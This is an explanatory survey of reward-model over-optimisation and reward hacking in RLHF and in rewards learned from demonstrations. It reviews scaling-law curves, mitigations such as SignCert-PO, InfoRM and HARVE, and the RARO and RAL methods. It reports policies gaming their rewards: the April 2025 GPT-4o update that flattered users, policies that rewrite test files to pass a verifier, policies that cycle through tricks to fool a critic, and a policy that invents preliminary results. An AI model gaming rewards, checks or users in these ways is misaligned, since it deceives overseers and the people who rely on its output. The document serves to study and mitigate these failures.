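For a simulated robot, researchers can write down the true reward. Nobody can do that for the quality of an answer to an open question, and having people judge every answer a policy produces during training would cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a large reward model play the part of the true reward. Many later tests follow their design:

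1. A language model writes pairs of answers to the same questions.
2. The large model, called the gold reward model, scores both answers, and the one with the higher score counts as preferred.
3. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from these comparisons.
4. The researchers freeze the proxy, optimise a policy against it and track the gold score, which the policy never receives.

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), trained on human comparisons. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 90,000 comparisons.

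### The over-optimisation curves

As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting policy. The gain in gold score closely followed one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

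The coefficient a describes how much the policy gains at first, and b describes how quickly over-optimisation cancels the gain. Each method has its own a and b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and the formula correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The paper shows its fitted coefficients only in graphs, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, a KL divergence of 4, with a gain of a²/(4b) = 1, or one standard deviation of the gold score. Reaching this peak takes about 147 samples per question. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4, but reaching that point would take about 24 million samples. A better proxy with b = 0.2 has a peak gain of 1.25, a quarter more, but reaching it takes about 1,400 samples.

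If a = 0.6 and b = 0.3 for reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) ≈ 2.7, where the KL divergence is 7.4 and the gain is 0.82. The gain falls to zero at a KL divergence of about 55. A training run can reach that point just by continuing, since each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning reaches a far higher KL divergence for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak gold score.

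Larger proxies had a smaller coefficient b. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a barely changed with the proxy's size, so a larger proxy helped mainly by delaying over-optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. The larger policy gained less because it started out better, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, though the paper tested only two policy sizes.

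Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of error. One is random noise in the proxy, which makes only part of each increase in proxy score real. That part is half if the noise and the gold score are normally distributed with the same variance. Such noise slows the gold score's rise but can never make it fall, so they attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the comparisons. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The simulated spoon went past the patient's mouth because of the same coverage problem.

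The formula also gives an estimate of what co-training could achieve. Suppose the developer trains a new proxy on fresh comparisons k times, and the policy covers a distance of d/k in each round. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k.$$

With the numbers above, using four rounds instead of one would raise the gain at d = 2.7 from 0.82 to 1.95. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when rounds are very short.

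Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

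### How many comparisons the optimisation can use

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the largest gain that M comparisons can support. In their model, the rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers are relevant to any given question. They prove that a policy with a KL divergence of at most K can gain no more than

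$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term arises because M comparisons contain at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others. The policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among them, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N). If every answer were relevant to every question, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise this limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. In this model, a developer should let the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because allowing less wastes data and allowing more risks over-optimisation.

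Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold score grew with √log M, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. This held for both best-of-n and an idealised form of KL-penalised training. For the two smallest proxies, it held even when Bradley-Terry noise changed a third of the labels. With the smallest proxy, however, log M fitted about as well as √log M.

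Each question had 300 comparisons, and larger datasets had more questions, so the smallest dataset covered only two. The curve may therefore reflect the value of more varied questions as much as the value of more comparisons. Each peak was also found using the gold score, which a developer working with real people would not have.

### Discounting answers that the proxy might misjudge

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent over-optimisation without changing the proxy. In its setup, the policy writes eight answers to each question. An answer's advantage is its proxy score minus the group's average, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A small error in the proxy can reverse the advantage's sign, so that training reinforces a bad answer.

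Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily this could happen. The last layer of a reward model computes a weighted sum of features, so the advantage of answer j is

$$A_j = w\cdot(h_j - \bar h),$$

where w contains the weights, h_j the answer's features and h̄ the average features of the group. The smallest change in the weights that brings the advantage to zero has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}.$$

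The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε is the size of the error to guard against. Suppose two answers have advantages of 1 and 0.2, and both have features at a distance of 2 from the average. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first advantage shrinks to 0.6 and the second becomes −0.2, so training now makes the second answer less likely. The calculation does not require knowing which feature the policy is exploiting.

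Ono and colleagues tested the method on summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR task) and following general instructions (AlpacaFarm). The table shows how often the gold model preferred the final policy's answer to a reference answer. Pythia and Qwen are families of language models, and the number is the policy's size in billions of parameters.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1 | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5 | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5 | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3 |
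|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble of three proxies (UWO) | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| Staying near familiar answers (BSPO) | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| Pessimistic proxy score (AdvPO) | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

On AlpacaFarm, ordinary reinforcement learning left both policies worse than they started. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy did end above its starting point, but it lost most of what it had gained, falling from a peak of 55.8% during training to 21.0% at the end. SignCert-PO finished 39 points ahead of it, but would have led by only about 4 points if ordinary training had been stopped at its peak. A developer without a gold score would not know when to stop. The researchers also used the gold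 model to choose the settings of every method in the table, so a developer without one might get worse results from all of them.

SignCert-PO still depends on the KL penalty. When the penalty was very weak, the gold score collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. Gao and colleagues had found that the penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence and acted only like stopping training early. The two results are compatible, since stopping early is enough to prevent a collapse.

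Updating the proxy helped about as much. Ono and colleagues tried an existing method that retrains the proxy during optimisation on answers from the current policy. In a single run, it raised the Pythia policy's result under ordinary training from 21.0% to 57.6%, and combining it with SignCert-PO gave 62.3%. This supports the prediction that co-training delays over-optimisation, but one run is not enough to estimate by how much.

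### Rewards for length and format

Other remedies are meant to keep wrong cues out of the reward model. The best-known of these cues is length. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback), Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.49 between an ordinary reward model's scores and answer length. They measured this on the hard part of the RM-Bench test, where the worse answer in each pair is deliberately longer and better formatted.

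An ordinary reward model can combine thousands of features with positive and negative weights, which makes a preference for longer responses hard to detect. Duan and colleagues' model allows only features and weights that are zero or positive, and training pushes most of them towards zero. It also treats both as uncertain, to avoid overconfidence when the labels are noisy. The correlation between reward and response length fell to 0.12.

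Removing most of that correlation did little to help the model choose the right answer. The paper's overall RM-Bench score is the average of the easy, normal and hard parts, which implies that accuracy on the hard part rose only from 34% to about 36%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. The remaining errors may come from format or from a failure to recognise the better content.

Duan and colleagues report that in a best-of-n test with a gold model, policies hacked the ordinary reward model as the KL divergence grew, while the gold score stayed in line with the new model's score. They also trained two 8-billion-parameter policies against a larger version of the new model and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge and skill. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points, but the individual scores in the same table give average gains of 7.5 and 0.2. Much of the first policy's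 gain comes from a single trivia benchmark. These benchmarks also test for hacking only indirectly, because a policy can become more long-winded without losing factual knowledge.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each answer into a short internal code. Training favours codes that predict which answer people preferred and penalises any other information they contain about the text. In principle, this removes details unrelated to preference.

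Developers can also use the code to detect hacking. In tests on four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as hacked had codes far from those of the starting policy's answers. Miao and colleagues measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the codes normally vary little. They flag an answer if less than 1% of ordinary answers would have a distance that large. Developers can stop training when the share of flagged answers rises, or replace the usual KL penalty with a penalty on the distance.

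The filter can remove only information that does not help to predict people's choices. If labellers often choose the longer answer, length is predictive, and training favours keeping it in the code. The detector can flag an answer that is unusual only because it is much better than anything the starting policy wrote, and it can miss a familiar kind of flattery because such flattery may not be unusual.

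Duan and colleagues compared both remedies on RewardBench, another collection of answer pairs. With a small model trained on 40,000 comparisons, InfoRM raised overall accuracy from 64.5% to 71.2%, and the non-negative model raised it to 72.5%. On the pairs designed to mislead, accuracy rose from 37% to 43% with either remedy, so both models still preferred the worse answer in most of these pairs.

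### Thirteen ways to mislead a reward model

A policy might also exploit cues other than length and format. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark that tests 13 patterns of reward hacking. It contains 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a "hacked" one. For 784 of the pairs, lawyers prepared questions and good answers on law, policy and compliance, and a language model rewrote each answer to add one specific flaw. The hacked answers in these pairs are on average only 1% longer than the good ones, so length cannot explain the results on them. The other 419 are general-purpose pairs from the misleading part of RewardBench.

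The patterns fall into five groups: fake or unsupported authority, broken reasoning, excessive agreement with the user, answers to a slightly different question, and polished writing that hides mistakes. The researchers tested eight public reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on 967 of the pairs. On average, the models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs, but each had at least one serious weakness. One model, GRM-Llama-3.2, preferred the good answer in every pair for one kind of broken reasoning, but in only 21% of pairs where the hacked answer left out necessary caveats. Larger models were not reliably better. The 20-billion-parameter model scored 80%, while a 3-billion-parameter model scored 83%.

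Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy, HARVE, that edits a finished reward model without retraining it. It takes pairs that fooled the model and calculates the average difference between the features of the hacked and good answers. This gives one direction in feature space for each pattern. The method then changes the weights of the last layer to

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w,$$

where P keeps only the part of w that lies along those directions. Setting α = 1 removes the reward for moving in them. The researchers chose α separately for each model, and it was always above 1, so the edited models penalise these directions.

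For each reward model, HARVE targeted the three or four professional patterns with the lowest scores. The paper reports an average improvement of 21 points on the targeted patterns, although the scores in its table suggest about 24. On the other patterns the average improvement was only about 1 point, so the edit mostly fixes flaws for which someone has already collected examples. It can also lower accuracy elsewhere, as it did for GRM-Llama-3.2, whose accuracy on hard mathematics pairs fell from 36% to 29%.

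RewardHackBench tests reward models on pairs of answers prepared in advance, without optimising a policy. A low score shows a weakness that a policy might exploit, but a high score is weaker evidence of safety, because optimisation can produce behaviour that the pairs do not contain, as it did in Tien and colleagues' simulations.

### What a gold model cannot detect

A gold score measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model. If the gold model overrates long answers, its labels favor them too much, and the proxy learns to overrate them. A policy that then writes longer answers raises both scores, and the experiment records an improvement. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

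One of their own examples illustrates the problem. For the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 sampling chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose a sentence about a tornado, which scored −0.34. That drop looks like ordinary over-optimisation. But best-of-30,000 chose a sentence about potholes, and the gold model gave it 0.55, a higher score than "A sponge", even though anyone who knows the riddle would prefer the sponge.

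Checking the final policy with a different judge can expose some of these errors. Ono and colleagues did this for the Pythia policy trained with SignCert-PO. Its summaries beat human-written ones 60% of the time according to the gold model, 79% according to GPT-4.1 Nano and 44% according to Gemma 3. All three judges ranked SignCert-PO above ordinary reinforcement learning, so the evidence that the method helps is stronger than the evidence for any one of these win rates. Language models may still share mistakes, especially if their training data overlap.

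Human judges avoid this problem but are expensive, so the samples tend to be small. Duan and colleagues had two experts compare 50 pairs of answers, each with one answer from a trained policy and one from the same model before training. One expert preferred the trained policy's answer in 52% of pairs and the untrained model's in 42%. The other preferred them in 50% and 20%, and the remaining pairs were ties. The result suggests that training improved the answers, but it does not show that the new reward model was the reason, because the experts did not also judge a policy trained on an ordinary reward model.

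### Flattery in a deployed model

A policy can also exploit human ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company published its own account the following month in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It noted that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers. The automated test results looked good, and a small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test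 for flattery, and the company released the update.

OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a version of the update without the new reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery that reward caused.

Thumbs ratings also differ from comparisons. Someone comparing two answers to the same question sees the frank one next to the flattering one, and any feelings about the question affect both equally. A user who gives a thumbs-up has usually seen only one answer, and the rating may reflect the topic or the user's mood as well as the answer's quality. Comparisons may therefore make flattery easier to notice, but people can still prefer the answer that agrees with them. A gold model trained on such preferences would probably have scored the flattering update as an improvement.

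## Language-model tests of rewards learned from demonstrations

The idea behind GAIL also applies to text. A classifier learns to distinguish an expert's answers from a language model's answers to the same questions, and its output serves as the reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) warn in *InverseRLignment* that such a classifier may learn who wrote an answer instead of how good it is.

### Telling authorship from quality

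Suppose 90% of the expert's answers and 10% of the model's contain a bulleted list, and the answers are otherwise alike. The best classifier then outputs 0.9 for an answer with a list and 0.1 for one without. Sun and van der Schaar apply the neutral formula, log D − log(1 − D), to the whole answer. Adding a list therefore raises the reward from −2.2 to 2.2, even if the list doesn't improve the answer. The expert's preferred verbs or formatting can dominate the reward in the same way.

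Their remedy keeps the expert's own text out of the classifier's training:

1. Fine-tune the model to imitate the demonstrations.
2. Collect answers from the model before and after this fine-tuning.
3. Train the classifier to tell the later answers from the earlier ones.

One model now writes both sets, just as one model usually writes both answers in a comparison. If the model did not learn one of the expert's habits, that habit no longer helps the classifier tell the sets apart. But habits the model did learn still affect the reward. If the fine-tuned model uses lists in 85% of its answers, adding a list raises the reward from −1.8 to 2.1.

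Sun and van der Schaar tested the remedy on a public set of requests from the AI company Anthropic, one part for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations. The researchers used them to fine-tune two small models, GPT-2 for harmlessness and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for helpfulness. They then used each reward for best-of-n sampling from the fine-tuned model and scored the chosen answers with gold reward models. The before-and-after reward did better than two rewards whose classifiers were trained on GPT-4's text, and it matched or beat a reward learned from human comparisons.

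GPT-4 then judged pairs of answers, with these results for the before-and-after reward and the reward from comparisons:

| Best-of-n with | Against | Harmlessness: won, tied, lost | Helpfulness: won, tied, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from demonstrations | Fine-tuned model alone | 68%, 15%, 18% | 93%, 4%, 3% |
| Reward from comparisons | Fine-tuned model alone | 49%, 26%, 25% | 94%, 4%, 2% |
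| Reward from demonstrations | Reward from comparisons | 42%, 35%, 23% | 32%, 30%, 38% |

Because GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and also judged the answers, it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. Only the reward learned from demonstrations could have benefited from this bias, yet it still lost slightly on helpfulness. The gold models had no link to the demonstrations, so their agreement makes the overall result more credible.

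### Mixing authors in both classes

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, faced the same problem with demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. Their method, R-AIRL, puts text by the expert and text by the policy in both classes. It is a co-trained method, and each round has four steps:

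1. The policy writes several solutions to a problem.
2. Solutions that reach the expert's final answer join the expert's solutions as good examples. The rest become bad examples.
3. The method inserts errors into copies of the expert's solutions and adds these to the bad examples.
4. The classifier trains on both classes, and the policy trains on the reward computed from the classifier's output.

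The expert's style no longer identifies a good solution, because the corrupted copies share it. Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as needing no verifier (a program that checks whether an answer is correct). But on a mathematics problem with one right answer, comparing the policy's answer with the expert's is much the same check. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how the method would do on tasks with many good answers.

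The classifier can score every token, every fifteenth token, or only the last one. For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Training | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | Medicine (MedReason) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the demonstrations | 70.1 | 48.1 | 65.4 |
| Reward on the last token | 85.8 | 48.5 | 67.1 |
| Reward on every fifteenth token | 78.8 | 50.6 | 66.3 |
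| Reward on every token | 38.4 | 43.8 | 66.5 |

Across three models and three datasets, the best of R-AIRL's three versions beat imitation in seven of nine cases. Picking the best version in each case gives R-AIRL an advantage over a method with only one version.

Fanconi and colleagues also looked for signs of hacking during training by tracking Qwen2.5-7B's learned reward, the classifier's accuracy and the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro. The learned reward could rise without a lasting increase in correct answers, and this happened more often when the classifier scored more tokens. The classifier's accuracy could also fall towards 50% only because the policy had become better at fooling it, although such a fall normally suggests that the policy has caught up with the expert. The researchers call this reward–task decoupling and attribute it to misclassified tokens. It is weaker evidence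 of hacking than a gold reward that starts to fall, because here the true reward only stops rising.

The same rewards did well in a test without optimisation. Fanconi and colleagues took correct solutions to the school problems, changed one number or operator in each, and found where the reward fell most sharply. With the Qwen2.5-7B classifier that scored every token, the drop was within one token of the error in 48% of cases, compared with about 11% by chance. Yet the policy trained on every-token rewards solved only 38% of the school problems, so a reward that helps locate errors in prepared solutions can still be a poor target for training.

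### A critic that can declare a tie

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, drop the check on the final answer. Their method, RARO, needs only questions and expert answers, without the expert's reasoning. One language model plays two roles, the policy and a critic:

1. The policy reads a question and writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. The critic reads the policy's answer next to the expert's. It reasons in writing, then picks out the expert's answer or declares a tie.
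3. On the mathematical tasks, the critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake. The policy earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
4. Training updates the model in both roles. Half of the critic's pairs contain new answers, and half come from a store of all the policy's earlier answers.

The critic receives two answers at once, as in learning from comparisons, but nobody has judged which answer is better. It is rewarded for identifying the expert's answer, even if the policy's answer is better.

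Allowing ties matters once the policy becomes good, because a critic forced to choose between two equally good answers could only guess, and the policy would earn 0 or 1 at random. The critic does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure of its choice. After about 150 training steps on advanced mathematics, it declared ties for around 70% of pairs.

The first test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 54.4% accuracy with RARO, compared with 57.7% when it trained on a verifier's reward and 40.7% when it only imitated the expert answers. Countdown is a favourable case for RARO because the critic can check a solution with a few calculations, which is much easier than finding one.

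The gap between RARO and training with the verifier's reward was wider on DeepMath, a collection of harder mathematics problems where checking an answer often requires solving the problem. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, RARO reached 41.3%, compared with 50.9% for the verifier's reward. With a 7-billion-parameter model, RARO reached 57.5%, compared with 66.2%.

### How the policy tricked a forgetful critic

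Cai and colleagues removed one part of RARO at a time and retrained the smaller model on DeepMath. They also report what went wrong in several of these runs.

| Part removed | Accuracy | Reported problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | |
| Sharing one model between both roles | 39.4% | |
| Option to declare a tie | 38.6% | |
| Expert's answer shown beside the policy's | 36.9% | The policy's reward varied widely |
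| Critic's written reasoning | 35.9% | The critic declared a tie every time |
| Store of earlier answers | 35.4% | The critic's reward swung up and down, then it declared only ties |

Each accuracy has a standard error of about two points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Removing the store of earlier answers lowered accuracy to the level of plain imitation (35.7%).

Cai and colleagues explain that without the store, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks. It used one trick until the critic learned to recognise it, then moved to another. By the time the critic could recognise the later tricks, it had forgotten the first, so the policy could use that one again. The critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps. Once the critic returned only ties, every answer earned 0.6, so the policy had no differences in reward to learn from.

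This result supports the earlier prediction that a co-trained reward needs to keep old attempts in its training data. It also shows a kind of hacking that freezing the reward would prevent, since a frozen reward can't forget what it has learned. However, freezing would also stop the reward from learning to reject new tricks.

The store did not make training stable on every task. When Cai and colleagues trained models to write poems, using about 40,000 published poems as demonstrations, the critic's and the policy's rewards both oscillated. The quality of the poems, as judged by GPT-5, also oscillated but rose overall. By the end, GPT-5 chose the 7-billion-parameter model's poem over the original in 25% of cases, compared with 6% after imitation. Cai and colleagues note that the critic may give high scores to very different answers at different points in training. The critic from the last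 step is therefore not necessarily the best guide to what makes a poem good.

### Judges larger than the policy

In RARO, the critic is never larger than the policy. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) separates the two so that the critic can be larger. In its method, RAL, the critic is a language-model classifier called the judge. The judge reads a question and a single answer, without the policy's reasoning, and outputs the probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. That probability is the policy's reward.

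Using the probability as the reward limits how much the policy can gain from one answer that completely fools the judge. If the judge's output rises from 0.99 to 0.999999, this reward rises by only 0.01, whereas the reward under the neutral formula rises from 4.6 to 13.8.

RAL also keeps the judge from becoming so accurate that the policy can learn little from it. After a warm-up period, training skips most of the judge's updates while its recent accuracy is above a threshold (75% on most tasks).

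Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on three tasks with a verifier. They used the verifier to measure the true reward, but not in RAL's training. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers, playing a version of Countdown in which the model writes its solution into a small program, and working out a molecule's chemical formula from a text description of its structure. The table gives scores out of 1, and a well-formed but wrong Countdown solution scores 0.2.

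| Task and policy size | Verifier's reward | RAL, judge as large as the policy | RAL, larger judge | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0.6 billion | 0.938 | 0.861 | 0.949 (4 billion) | 0.005 |
| Countdown, 1.7 billion | 0.858 | 0.718 | 0.878 (32 billion) | 0.449 |
| Chemical formulas, 8 billion | 0.679 | 0.773 | 0.816 (32 billion) | 0.945 |

With a large enough judge, RAL matched the verifier on multiplication and Countdown, within the margin of error. On Countdown, smaller judges stopped improving the policy or made it worse as training continued. Rewards from larger judges also followed the size of the policy's errors more closely. On chemical formulas, RAL beat the verifier, perhaps because the judge can score a near miss above a wild guess, while the verifier gives every wrong answer the same reward. Plain imitation did better than both on that task.

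Several choices make these results look better than a developer without a verifier could expect. Bou and colleagues report the best score that each policy reached at any point, which hides any later decline, and they trained RAL for longer than the policies that used the verifier. The judge's instructions also describe the goal, so the judge did not have to infer from the demonstrations alone that correctness was the goal. The multiplication instructions describe the demonstrations as exact products, and the Countdown instructions list the rules of a valid solution.

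### When the judge was frozen

In a further experiment with a much vaguer task, an 8-billion-parameter policy had to write a plausible abstract for a research paper on any subject. The demonstrations were 5,000 abstracts from medicine and biomedicine, but the policy's instructions did not mention those fields, so it could learn about them only from the reward.

With a co-trained 14-billion-parameter judge, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical. They grew more alike at first, then became about as varied as they had been originally. The reward followed a sawtooth pattern, rising when the policy found features that fooled the judge and falling when the judge learned to recognise them, which pushed the policy towards the remaining differences.

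Bou and colleagues compared this with a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which saw a generated abstract beside a real one and had to pick the real one. The policy earned 1 if Haiku picked wrongly and 0 otherwise. They also told Haiku in its instructions that the real abstracts were medical and biomedical.

The reward from Haiku rose steadily, but at the end of training, 125 of 128 abstracts from the policy described the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. They differed in wording and contained convincing details, such as shell lengths and statistical tests. But their field was environmental toxicology, and the biomedical field never appeared.

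Haiku compared only one generated abstract at a time with a real one, so it could not detect that the policy kept writing about oysters. A co-trained judge would soon have learned to treat the word "oyster" as a sign of the policy. Haiku could recognise the wrong field, since Bou and colleagues used the same model, with different instructions, to measure how many abstracts were biomedical. The problem was that the first instructions rewarded abstracts for looking real.

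The experiment does not compare rewards learned from demonstrations with rewards learned from comparisons, because the frozen judge was a general language model following written instructions, not a model trained on people's preferences between abstracts. It also does not isolate the effect of freezing the judge, because Haiku was a different model from RAL's judge, saw two abstracts instead of one and gave only rewards of 0 or 1. A cleaner test would stop updating RAL's own judge partway through training and change nothing else.

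### Combining demonstrations with a verifier

A policy can also hack a verifier. In the Countdown task, the model returns both its solution and the file that tests it, so it can rewrite the test to accept any solution. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani et al., 2026) studies this problem. According to Bou and colleagues, its method multiplies the verifier's reward by the output of a classifier trained on demonstrations.

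Because the two rewards are multiplied, an answer needs both. An answer that copies the expert's style but fails the test gets zero. An answer that passes by rewriting the test gets little reward if the classifier detects the cheating. If the classifier gives 0.5 to an honest solution and 0.05 to one with a rewritten test, the product is ten times higher for the honest solution, whereas the verifier alone would reward both equally. This protection depends on the classifier's input containing evidence of the cheating and on the demonstrations being free of cheating.

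Damani and others had observed policies that rewrote the test, but they had first trained those policies on examples of cheating to induce the behaviour. Bou and colleagues did not use such examples and saw little cheating with RAL. The policies may never have had a tendency to cheat, so this is not strong evidence that a reward learned from demonstrations prevents cheating. The judge was also told directly whether the test file had changed, which few real tasks would provide, and the file was unchanged in every demonstration.

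Bou and colleagues also trained policies on the product of the verifier and classifier rewards. On multiplication and Countdown, the product did about as well as the verifier alone. On chemical formulas, it raised the score from 0.679 to 0.776, so the classifier can add useful information even when there is no reward hacking.

### Resemblance without quality

The policy is still rewarded for resembling the expert after the classifier can no longer use formatting or vocabulary to tell them apart. One example is Bou and colleagues' largest experiment, in which a policy with 32 billion parameters learned to write abstracts for research proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from their titles alone. The judge had 235 billion parameters and trained on about 20,000 real abstracts. A third of its training examples involved earlier answers by the policy.

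Experts who had or were studying for a doctorate in a biomedical field tried to pick the generated abstract from a pair containing one real and one generated abstract. They chose wrongly 55% of the time, up from 44% before training. Five language models chose wrongly about 35% of the time, up from at most 4% before training.

Real proposals often describe preliminary results, and the policy learned to make them up. Given a title about treating kidney injury, it wrote that "our preliminary studies demonstrated" a benefit in mice and that the treatment had outperformed a named drug. Invented results are worse than none for a researcher who wants help with a real proposal, but the judge rewards them because they make the abstract look more like the demonstrations. The paper suggests that future work give real results to both the policy and the judge, so that the judge could check the abstract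 against them.

More demonstrations would not fix this error, because the extra abstracts would also describe results. The error resembles learning a wrong cue in a simulation, except that here the cue does indicate quality in an expert's abstract, because an expert who reports a result has usually done the experiment. The policy can report a result without doing an experiment.

Rewarding resemblance to the expert also limits how far the policy can surpass the expert. Suppose 20% of the expert's answers contain an error and none of the policy's do. A perfect classifier that sees equal numbers of both gives a correct answer a score of 0.8/(0.8 + 1), or about 0.44, because correct answers are more typical of the policy. It gives an answer with an error a score of 1, because only the expert makes errors. The reward therefore pushes the policy back towards making mistakes. Matching the expert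 still keeps the policy from doing much worse than the expert, in line with the guarantee for imitation.

This problem does not show up in the mathematical tasks because their demonstrations were correct. Bou and colleagues computed the products exactly and kept only Countdown solutions that passed a check, and Cai and colleagues discarded puzzles that GPT-5 could not solve. A policy that matches an expert who is always right cannot score any higher. In Sun and van der Schaar's test of harmlessness, a policy that imitated GPT-4 did score higher than GPT-4's own answers, but GPT-4 had refused some of the requests, which may have lowered its score.

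### Optimising hard against a frozen reward

For rewards learned from comparisons, gold-reward curves show what happens when a policy keeps optimising a frozen proxy. None of the main experiments in these four papers freezes a finished reward learned from demonstrations and trains a new policy against it with reinforcement learning. The theory gives some idea of what to expect from such an experiment.

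Suppose a perfect classifier learns to separate the expert, π_E, from the starting policy, π_ref, and the developer then freezes it. Under the neutral formula, the reward of an answer is log(π_E/π_ref). A policy that maximises this reward with a KL penalty of strength β becomes

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

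At β = 1, the starting policy cancels out and the new policy reproduces the expert. With a weaker penalty, the new policy exaggerates the differences between the expert and the starting policy. The table shows this for a question with three possible answers. One of them is a slip that the expert makes once in a thousand answers and the starting policy makes once in a million.

| Answer | Starting policy | Expert, and new policy at β = 1 | New policy at β = 0.5 | New policy at β = 0.25 |
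|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 30% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| Mediocre | 90% | 69.9% | 22% | under 0.01% |
| Slip | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 41% | over 99.99% |

The slip gets the highest reward because it is the strongest evidence that an answer came from the expert, even though the expert rarely makes it. The classifier in this example makes no error, and more demonstrations would not change its output. A real classifier would also make mistakes about answers that were rare in its training data. Co-training would correct the exaggerated reward.

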